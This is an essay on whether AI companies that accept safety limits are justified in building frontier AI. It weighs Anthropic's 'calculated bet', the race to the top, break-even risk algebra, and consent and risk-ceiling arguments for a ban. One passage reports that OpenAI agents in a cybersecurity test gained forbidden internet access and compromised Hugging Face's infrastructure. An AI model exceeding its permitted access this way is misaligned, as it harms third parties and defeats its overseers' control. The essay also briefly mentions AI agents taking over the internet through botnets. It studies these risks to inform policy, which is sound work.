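# Who should build frontier AI: the moral responsibility of developers who accept safety limits

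## The developers, the limits on them and the question of responsibility

A few companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several of them warn publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe but keep building it. One is Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants those models to have, says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves". Anthropic denies that this is a contradiction and calls it a "calculated bet".

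OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds a similar pair of views. In its November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It also says it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control.

These companies have fairly specific dangers in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): people could lose control of AI systems, attackers could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and the economy could suffer serious disruption. He writes that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Others in the industry would put the danger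 lower or further off. But even if Amodei is wrong about the date, a company that believes in such dangers and builds anyway faces the questions of whether it may do so and whether accepting limits on how it builds makes a difference.

### The developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The number of frontier developers depends on what counts as "near". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank on AI safety, graded nine leading companies, which NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. The group at the very front is smaller. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all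 released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, and Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max in the same period. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts seven new models from Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, compared with 11 from Google, 12 from Anthropic and 14 from OpenAI. Before the November releases, the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that he thought Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier and the rest would struggle to catch up.

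### Where the limits come from

Restraint means any limit on what a developer builds, trains or releases. A developer can set the limit itself, agree on it with its rivals, or be required by law to follow it.

Developers that limit themselves usually do so through a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and when the developer would stop. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

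Under a framework of this sort, the developer tests what a new model can do, such as how well it breaks into protected computer systems. It then compares the result with the threshold and holds the model back if the safeguards for that level are not ready. OpenAI followed roughly these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. Business Standard reported that the company first saw preliminary evidence that Astra might reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI, which had defined that level itself, later concluded that Astra had reached it and delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

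Self-imposed limits can also be more ad hoc. In November 2026, while Amodei was calling for the whole field to slow down, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors (Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*).

Agreements between companies are harder to illustrate because most existing ones limit their members very little. The legal scholar Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though he notes that very few details are public. Sharing information may well make models safer, but it does not restrict what a company can train. A clearer example of restraint, which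 Felstead lists as a possibility, would be several developers promising one another to pause development if a model breaches certain safety thresholds. Such pacts may be rare partly for legal reasons. Agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law, and Felstead thinks that even the prospect of an antitrust case could put companies off.

An example of a limit set by law is Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which Felstead cites for the duties it places on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough for a failure to spread widely through society. These providers must evaluate their models, mitigate the risks and report on them, whether or not they ever volunteered to do so.

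These kinds of restraint differ more in who can lift them than in how strict they are. A company can rewrite its own framework at any time without anyone's consent. To get out of an agreement, it has to break its word to the other parties or persuade them to release it, and to change a law it needs a legislature. A strict framework is therefore hard to rank against a mild law, because the framework may require more of the developer this year and nothing the next.

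### Cause, duty and blame

People who ask whether Anthropic or OpenAI is "responsible" for the dangers of AI may mean different things. They may mean that the company's actions helped cause some harm. They may mean that it has a duty to prevent the harm, which it can have before anything has happened and even if the harm would be mostly someone else's doing. Or they may mean that it deserves blame, meaning that it did wrong, knew or should have known what it was doing, and could have done otherwise.

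In ordinary life, causing harm, having a duty to prevent it and deserving blame for it often occur separately. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes the crash, but nobody blames her if she kept the car in good order. A lifeguard who sleeps through a drowning did not push the swimmer in, but he deserves blame because he failed in his duty to pull the swimmer out. If he had been awake and swum as fast as he could but still arrived too late, he would have had the same duty but deserved no blame.

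Suppose a criminal gang uses a developer's model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The gang caused the deaths, but the developer may also have caused them, since a harm can have several causes and one party's guilt does not clear the others. The answer depends on how much the model contributed. If the gang could have written the same software unaided, the contribution was small. If it could have got the same help from another company's model, the case is harder, because this developer's model did help but the patients would have died anyway. Whether that excuses the developer is one of the main disputes about frontier AI.

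Any duty the developer has began before the gang used the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. If so, developers have the kind of control over the outcome that normally gives people a duty to take care. How long the duty lasts depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the gang's account, but one that publishes an open model, which anyone can download and modify, has to do nearly all of its safety work before release because it cannot recall the copies.

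Blame needs more detail about what the developer knew. Imagine that it tested the model against requests like the gang's for months, and that the gang got through with a trick nobody had seen before. Then imagine instead that the company's own testers found the trick, reported it, and watched their managers release the model on schedule. The model plays the same part in the deaths in both versions, but most people would blame the company far more in the one where the managers knew. They would probably blame those managers to some extent even if no gang had ever turned up and nobody had died. (Philosophers discuss this under the name of moral luck, and they disagree about whether the reckless company that gets away with it is any less blameworthy than the one that does not.)

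I have described the careful developer as having done its duty, and here a good deal is hidden in the word.

Months of honest testing are enough if developers only have a duty to take reasonable care, but if their duty is never to build a system that could cause such harm, no amount of testing fulfils it, and careful developers breach it as well as reckless ones.

Arguments about AI companies often confuse these senses. Amodei writes that Anthropic, by working carefully and inducing others to copy it, could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. That is a claim about causes, and it could be true even if the company still owed something to people its models harmed. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that a company's model contributed to some harm and treat blame as proven. The companies' public warnings bear mainly on blame. A developer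 that has published a list of ways its product could go wrong can hardly claim later that it did not know about them, although a developer that never looked for them has little excuse either.

Catastrophic risk makes a developer's responsibility unusual because most of the people exposed to the risk are not the developer's customers and never agreed to take it. A patient offered a new medicine can read the leaflet and refuse. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had no such choice in July 2026. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test gained internet access they were not supposed to have and, as Business Standard reported, compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

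### Four positions and what divides them

Anthropic holds that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have a developer at the frontier that accepts stricter limits than its least careful rivals do. Opponents of building frontier AI at all hold that no one, however careful, should build systems that could cause a catastrophe. Others hold that winning the race matters most. According to Alberto, Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown. Supporters of a common limit want it to bind every developer, so that careful ones do not fall behind because of their caution.

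A person or company can hold parts of several of these positions. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier and also wants legislation that would cover its competitors. One of his reasons for not stopping altogether is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is also an argument for winning the race. OpenAI also wants developers to keep competing, commercially and nationally, while they work out common standards.

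Much of the disagreement is about whether "someone else would build it" excuses anyone. Anthropic's bet starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Someone who thinks no one should build such AI can accept that forecast and still deny that it gives any company permission to take part.

There is also a factual dispute about whether a careful entrant speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though he thinks the good example justifies it. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example draws its rivals into a race for better safety practices but also into the race to superintelligence, and he considers even the best practices on offer woefully inadequate.

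A company that slows down alone may lose customers, capital and researchers to those that do not. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If companies tend to break their promises of restraint under that pressure, the case for a developer bound by safety limits is much weaker, and the case for a limit that companies cannot lift by themselves is stronger.

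The remaining question is who has the authority to decide who builds frontier AI. The companies claim less of this authority than one might expect. OpenAI writes that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. But "society" could mean a national parliament, a group of governments or the customers who buy the product. Meanwhile, the companies are deciding much of this themselves by continuing to build.

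## The case for having a safety-bound developer at the frontier

Anthropic's "calculated bet" is one company's version of an argument that any careful company could make. It is an argument for having a safety-bound developer at the frontier, one that accepts stricter limits than its least careful rivals. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does.
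2. Developers differ in how safely they would build it.
3. A careful developer can lower the risk only if it is competitive.
4. So a careful developer should compete.

Three of the people who have defended the argument at length, Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, work for Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025, made his case that July in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is married to Anthropic's president and told his interviewer that he was not exactly a neutral party. Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained why he was making the same move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Much of the testimony about how well the strategy works comes from people with a reason to think well of it, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

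### Would it happen anyway?

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders started the company because they believed AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident that it would go well. They admitted that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong.

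That supports only the claim that powerful AI is coming soon, not the more important half of the premise, that it is coming whatever any one company does. Powerful AI could be coming soon because a handful of companies are pushing so hard, in which case one of them dropping out might matter a good deal.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky imagines that Anthropic announces it is quitting frontier AI development. He thinks its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. He then imagines that everyone who shares his worries stays away from AI companies. Even then, he expects only a slight slowdown, because the remaining companies would absorb the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but he thinks slowing it this way would do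 more harm than good.

Many critics see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better for itself by going ahead, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all held back. Karnofsky agrees that a company that raced in that situation would be part of the problem, much like someone who drops litter, but he denies that the race is like this. He says too many of the players do not want to slow down at all, some because they do not believe in the risks and some perhaps because they would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. Carlsmith similarly argues that acting on the policy you wish everyone would follow makes sense if the others reason roughly as you do, but that some companies in the race say they will go ahead regardless.

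Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the leaders of other companies might be more worried than they let on. Karnofsky doubted it and said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg secretly wanted to slow down.

Fourteen months later, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Musk replied "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said he agreed, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk's post did not commit him to slowing down, and the same article notes that his company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Still, the claim that rivals don't want to slow down is harder to make now than it was in 2025.

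Amodei himself gives more weight to his fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. If he is right about who would take a careful developer's place, having that developer at the frontier is a bigger improvement over the alternative.

### Does it matter who builds it?

In his November essay, Amodei says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

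thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, replies that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. He seems right about that. If every company that builds superintelligence with present methods runs about the same risk, there is little point in making sure that a careful one does it.

Carlsmith comes close to sharing this worry, though he recently joined Anthropic. He does not believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have AI systems that are not yet superintelligent solve the problem for us, under great commercial pressure and with little chance to learn from failures. Developers could still differ in how well they carry out a bad plan, but the difference may be much smaller for superintelligence than for today's models, where ordinary safeguards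 do much to reduce the risk. The difference also depends on whether careful companies stay careful under competition.

### What only a competitive company can do

The third premise is too strong. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that plenty of organisations outside the companies do excellent safety work and that non-profits have a neutrality no company can offer. But he claims that some ways of reducing the risk are open only, or mainly, to a company with some of the most powerful or most popular models. His case rests mostly on three of these.

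One way a safety-bound developer can help, according to Karnofsky, is to make safety measures cheap enough that rivals will copy them. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). Anthropic put a good deal of effort into getting the filters to work at all, and then more into making them cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt. Karnofsky compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its own merits.

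Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has already spread through the whole industry. Karnofsky mentions it with some caution, because people dispute whether it makes AI safer or just more useful. The dispute points to a weakness in this route, since the measures that spread most easily also improve the product, and companies might well have adopted them anyway.

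A frontier company can also try out policies that regulators may later require. Karnofsky, who helped devise the first safety frameworks in 2023, intended them partly as prototypes for regulation. A rule might require, for example, that a model able to help an ordinary person make a biological weapon be hard to jailbreak. By trying to follow such a rule, a company learns what compliance takes and where the rule is badly drafted. Soon after Anthropic adopted its framework, for instance, its security team said it could not comply without more staff, and it got them. Karnofsky thought that by July 2025 most of the AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from these frameworks.

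A tested draft of regulation is more useful if legislators are slow, and Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that they move very slowly compared with AI. Anthropic published its own proposal for regulation alongside that essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, provide system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and risks) for high-risk models, and release a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already published such documents voluntarily.

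thezvi values the voluntary risk reports, which he says often reveal things embarrassing to the companies that write them. But he doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A legislature can copy the paperwork of a careful company more easily than its good faith.

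The remaining route is to gather evidence about what advanced AI can do and how people use it. Karnofsky's example is Clio, an Anthropic system for tracking trends in how people use its models while preserving customers' privacy. This route requires a developer to have customers whose usage it can study, but it does not depend on rivals copying anything.

Evidence of danger may also be more persuasive when it comes from a company that loses money by publishing it. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic has unusual credibility here and should therefore choose carefully when to warn of danger. That is sensible advice, but outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet company is saving its credibility for the right moment or protecting its sales.

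All this takes money and staff that less careful rivals can spend on competing, a burden Wiblin called the "safety tax". Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the burden is partly offset because many of Anthropic's best people work there precisely because they want to take it on. When Wiblin asked what would happen if fiercer competition forced the company to put nearly everything into keeping up, Karnofsky called that scenario "a very strong possibility".

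### The race to the top

Other laboratories would need a reason to do the copying that Karnofsky hopes for. In the research note *Anthropic*, Matuschak criticises *Core views on AI safety* on this point, asking why they would pay any attention to safety work that Anthropic publishes.

Amodei's answer is the race to the top, the strategy of adopting a safety practice so that customers, recruits and regulators press rivals to copy it. Amodei is careful to say that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The version he describes in most detail works through hiring:

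1. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, which he calls X, and becomes known for it.
2. People with offers from several companies choose Anthropic, and some of them do so because of X.
3. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. Once a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail".

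He says the company has recruited thousands of candidates, and that customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. If a rival adopts X, Anthropic loses its hiring advantage and needs a new practice to stand out again. This is presumably why he calls it a race.

The mechanism is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company and they can choose where to work. But Amodei does not say which rivals adopted which practices. thezvi likes the idea but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because people there expect to hear it. The company that lost the candidate then overestimates how much recruits care about that practice. Even so, thezvi thinks the effects are usually good.

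In one public example, from September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Within days, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India reported. No regulator had required either company to do this. By December, though, thezvi was reporting that neither company had given its evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect.

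How far a practice spreads probably depends on its cost. Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours the example of the cage-free egg campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains for pledges one by one, and once a few had agreed, the rest followed quickly. He estimates that companies have kept about half of their pledges, maybe more. He says the campaigns worked only because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals. He thinks something similar could make AI safer, but that reaching a really low level of risk would require governments to bind everyone to the same rules.

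Restraint that slows a developer down is much harder to spread this way. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He hoped that steps like this would be useful to others. A rival loses very little by copying a good jailbreak filter, but it would lose six weeks by copying the delay and gains six weeks on Anthropic by ignoring it.

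### When entry lowers the total risk

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that the careful company should compete, because its presence may make the others hurry and become more dangerous. Simple algebra gives the condition under which entry is worthwhile.

If the careful company stays out, one of the others builds powerful AI, with a risk of catastrophe r_o. If the careful company enters, it gets there first with probability p, and the risk is then its own, r_s. With probability 1 − p one of the others still gets there first. Their risk is no longer r_o, though, because they now have an extra competitor. Let d be the net rise in their risk that the entry causes. The total risk with entry is

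p × r_s + (1 − p) × (r_o + d)

and entry helps if this is less than r_o. Multiplying out and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

p(r_o − r_s) > (1 − p)d

The left side is the gain from the careful company winning instead of a less careful one, multiplied by the chance that it wins. The right side is the harm the careful company does if it enters and loses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a one in four chance of winning (p = 0.25), and that the risk is 15% if it wins (r_s = 0.15) and 30% if another developer does (r_o = 0.30). These numbers are not estimates. The left side is 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.0375, and dividing by 0.75 gives d < 0.05. The company therefore does good on balance only if it raises the others' risk by less than five percentage points. If it raises their risk by three points, the total risk falls from 30% to 28.5%. If it raises their risk by eight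 points, the total rises to just over 32%, even though the company's own risk is still 15%.

The limit on d moves a lot when the other numbers change:

| Chance of getting there first (p) | Entrant's risk (r_s) | Others' risk (r_o) | Entry helps if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | about 0.017 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | about 0.017 |

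The bottom row should worry a safety-bound developer. It describes a company that started out careful but became less careful to keep up, raising its risk from 15% to 25%. The company is still safer than its rivals, but it has lost two thirds of its margin for doing harm by racing.

If rivals copy the entrant's safety practices, and this lowers their risk by more than the extra haste raises it, d is negative. The right side of the condition is then negative too, so entry can help even when p is close to zero. Suppose the company has a 1% chance of getting there first and its example cuts the others' risk by two percentage points. The total risk falls from 30% to about 27.9%, almost entirely because other companies behave better. This is why the race to the top matters so much to Anthropic's case. Without it, the company has to win fairly often to justify having entered, whereas copying that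 outweighs the extra haste could let it do good even if it loses.

The condition leaves out at least one important possibility, which is that other developers may build the same thing a few months after the first. If the careful company wins with a 15% risk, a rival then builds its own system with a 30% risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5%. If the careful company had stayed out, the chance would have been 30%. Getting there first therefore helps only if it makes the later systems less dangerous, and much of the argument depends on whether it can. Amodei thinks it can, because well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

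### Setting an example from second place

Amodei says that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but he admits in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. thezvi uses this admission to question why Anthropic should try to lead. He concludes that it could set its example from second place, or from level with the leader, while doing less to drive everyone towards superintelligence.

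Whether that would be better depends on how much a leader makes the others rush. With the same illustrative risks, the total risk is 27.6% if a company in second place has a 10% chance of getting there first and a slightly good influence on the others (d = −0.01). If the company leads instead, with a 40% chance of getting there first, the total is 25.2% when d = 0.02, so it should lead. When d = 0.08, the total is 28.8%, so it should stay in second place. Both the objection and the reply therefore need evidence about the speed of the race.

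Defenders reply that a company has no influence without a competitive product. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a few years ago he feared Anthropic would have to choose between being irrelevant and behaving like everybody else. A company that falls behind has less to offer the researchers it wants to hire, and it can no longer study the behaviour of the most capable models because it does not have them. He also thinks politicians listen to companies partly because they want to know how a rule will affect business. These are reasons to be competitive, but a company in a close second place is still competitive. To answer thezvi, the defenders would have to show that second place is hard to hold, and they might be able to. Karnofsky mentions a common worry that an advantage in AI will compound until one company is far ahead of the rest, which could leave a company that had aimed to be second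 too far behind to compete.

Anthropic may once have planned something like what thezvi recommends. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Carlsmith finds at least some evidence that early investors got this impression. He also thinks that Anthropic made sacrifices to hold back, and that its reluctance was therefore genuine while it lasted. In his view, a company that benefits from sincere reluctance and later gives it up has not broken a promise, though he would hold the change against Anthropic if the company had made an actual commitment.

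### Carlsmith's judgement

Anyone weighing these considerations has to guess at most of the quantities, and Carlsmith is unusually open about guessing. He judges that Anthropic is "net positive in expectation", meaning that, averaged over the ways things might turn out, he expects the world to be better with it. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do some of the good things that frontier companies are especially well placed to do, such as sharing safety research on frontier models, showing people alarming behaviour in those models, and supporting the right regulations and pauses. He thinks the value of these outweighs the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

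He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he gives reasons to distrust the comparison. Without Anthropic, some of its staff would be doing safety work at non-profits, in governments or at other AI companies, and hiring so many of them may be one of the ways Anthropic does harm. He is also wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

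Carlsmith sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys the entire future of the human species, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify that risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway, though whether that excuses the builder remains open. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

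A company that justifies competing by the expected effects should also be able to say when it would stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, told 80,000 Hours that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would lead governments and rivals to take the danger seriously, or whether they would laugh and carry on. That is consistent with the rest of his case, but it means that the less a company's rivals care about safety, the less reason it has to stop, even as its own model begins to look dangerous. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and work on advocacy or on safety research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

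## The case that no one should build it

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to stop building frontier AI. Others think it should never have started, and that its rivals should stop too. They argue that if an AI system may kill or disempower everyone, a company isn't justified in building it just because it is more careful than its rivals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, hold the bleakest version of this view. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. They argue that developers grow an AI by training it instead of designing it part by part, so they cannot choose exactly what it will want. A superintelligence that wanted something slightly different from what its makers intended would,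 they say, have little reason to leave people the resources they live on, and nobody would get a second attempt. They want governments to agree on an international ban on building one.

Yudkowsky and Soares put both the careful company's risk and its rivals' risk close to 100%. The difference between the two risks in the break-even condition is then close to zero, so a careful company can do almost no good by winning. Their case therefore rests largely on a forecast. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so if he accepted their forecast, they would not need to change his ethics.

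Other critics object without relying on such a grim forecast. Several people who argue with Anthropic's defenders on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, would oppose building frontier AI even if a developer's care halved the risk. They compare it to murder, arguing that a man who learns that several people plan to kill his neighbour is still not allowed to try it himself, even if his attempt is slightly less likely to succeed.

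Some AI company employees also want a ban. A number of them endorsed a bill to outlaw superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

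People who think no one should build frontier AI give three reasons, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others. They say that the public never consented to the risk, that the risk is too high no matter who takes it, and that no principle justifies letting one company build it while forbidding the rest.

### Consent

Most people believe they have a right not to be killed, but it is less clear whether they have a right not to be put at risk. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If every small chance of killing someone violated her rights, nobody could drive a car or light a gas stove in a block of flats. If putting someone at risk never violated his rights, a man who played Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger would wrong him only if the gun went off.

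The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looks for a position between these in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Other considerations can override that right, but it isn't enough that the total benefits exceed the total harms, because one group may get the benefits while another suffers the harms. Hansson considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

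Driving can pass this test. A driver endangers the people she passes, and they endanger her when they drive. Nearly everyone benefits from living in a place with ambulances and delivery vans, including most people who never learn to drive. Drivers don't have to ask each pedestrian for permission. But the system has to be fair. If a rich district sent all its lorries through a poor one, the poor district's residents could reasonably complain, even if they bought some of the goods.

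The risks of frontier AI are much less reciprocal. A farmer in Bangladesh can't expose Anthropic's shareholders to any comparable danger in return. Most countries also require drivers to carry insurance so that the damage they cause can be paid for. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told America's financial regulator in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance also couldn't compensate anyone if the incident killed everyone.

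It is harder to say whether the risk is in the farmer's interest, since AI might bring her better medicine and a higher income. Whether people would accept the risk also depends on their situation. A woman of seventy with an incurable cancer might accept a 15% chance of dying in a catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child would almost certainly refuse it on the child's behalf. A developer of superintelligence cannot offer the woman that chance of a cure without imposing the same risk on the child.

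A simple version of the consent argument, in which everyone has a veto, fails because it would have ruled out railways, vaccination and most other things that made people safer in the long run. Hansson's version avoids this objection because it gives nobody a veto. It requires a fair system, which frontier AI lacks now but might acquire.

The argument therefore supports a ban until certain conditions hold, not necessarily a permanent one. Many campaigners ask for a conditional ban. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, one of the groups suing the AI companies, wants a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a prohibition on superintelligence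 until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, an earlier bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, quotes their appeal in its findings.

Defenders of a careful developer have a better reply, which is that less careful ones already endanger the public. They compare the careful developer to a surgeon who operates on a patient who would otherwise die. The operation might kill the patient, but it improves the chance of survival.

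The critics answer that surgeons need consent too, and that a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be committing a crime even if the patient recovered. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient who cannot be asked, but that exception doesn't apply to the public, because governments could put the question to voters, or at least to legislatures. AI companies have had years to ask governments to do this.

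Whether people would agree to the race also depends on the alternatives. If the only choice were between a race with a careful company and a slightly more dangerous race without one, most people would probably choose the first. Many of them would choose no race at all if they could. The defenders' reply therefore depends on treating the race as fixed, and on whether a company in the race can use its rivals as an excuse.

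### A ceiling on the risk

In the illustration of the break-even condition, the careful company runs a 15% risk of catastrophe and its rivals run 30%. For people who believe in an absolute threshold, 15% is not acceptable just because it is half the rivals' risk. An airline whose planes crashed on 15% of flights could not defend itself by pointing to a competitor whose planes crashed twice as often. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that anonymous plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in 2023 accused AI companies of putting society on a plane that more than half of surveyed experts gave at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

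Safety regulators already set ceilings of this kind for other industries. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial risk is intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year. For a single accident that kills fifty people or more, it suggests a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. A company below these ceilings must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so being safer than a competitor counts only after the company has met the absolute standard.

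A 15% risk of an accident that might kill eight billion people, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1.6% a year. That is roughly 80 times the British limit for an accident that kills fifty people.

The companies' own estimates are no more comforting. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that in 2025 Amodei suggested a 25% chance of AI development leading to disastrous outcomes. He was describing the whole field, not just Anthropic, and a disastrous outcome need not mean that everyone dies. Nobody can measure such a probability. But even if his figure were a hundred times too high, the risk spread over ten years would still exceed the limit for a chemical plant.

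The guesswork is also a problem for the threshold. A company that has never looked for dangers in its models can announce a risk of one in a million and meet the threshold. A threshold is therefore of little use unless the builder has to prove to someone else that its risk is low enough. No developer of superintelligence could do that with present methods, so such a threshold would amount to a ban for now.

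The ceiling is harder to defend when only the careful company obeys it. In the earlier example where the company's entry raises its rivals' risk by three percentage points, the total risk is 28.5% if it enters and 30% if it stays out. With a little over eight billion people alive, the extra 1.5 percentage points amount to more than 120 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the ceiling binds the company whatever its rivals do has to say that it should still stay out.

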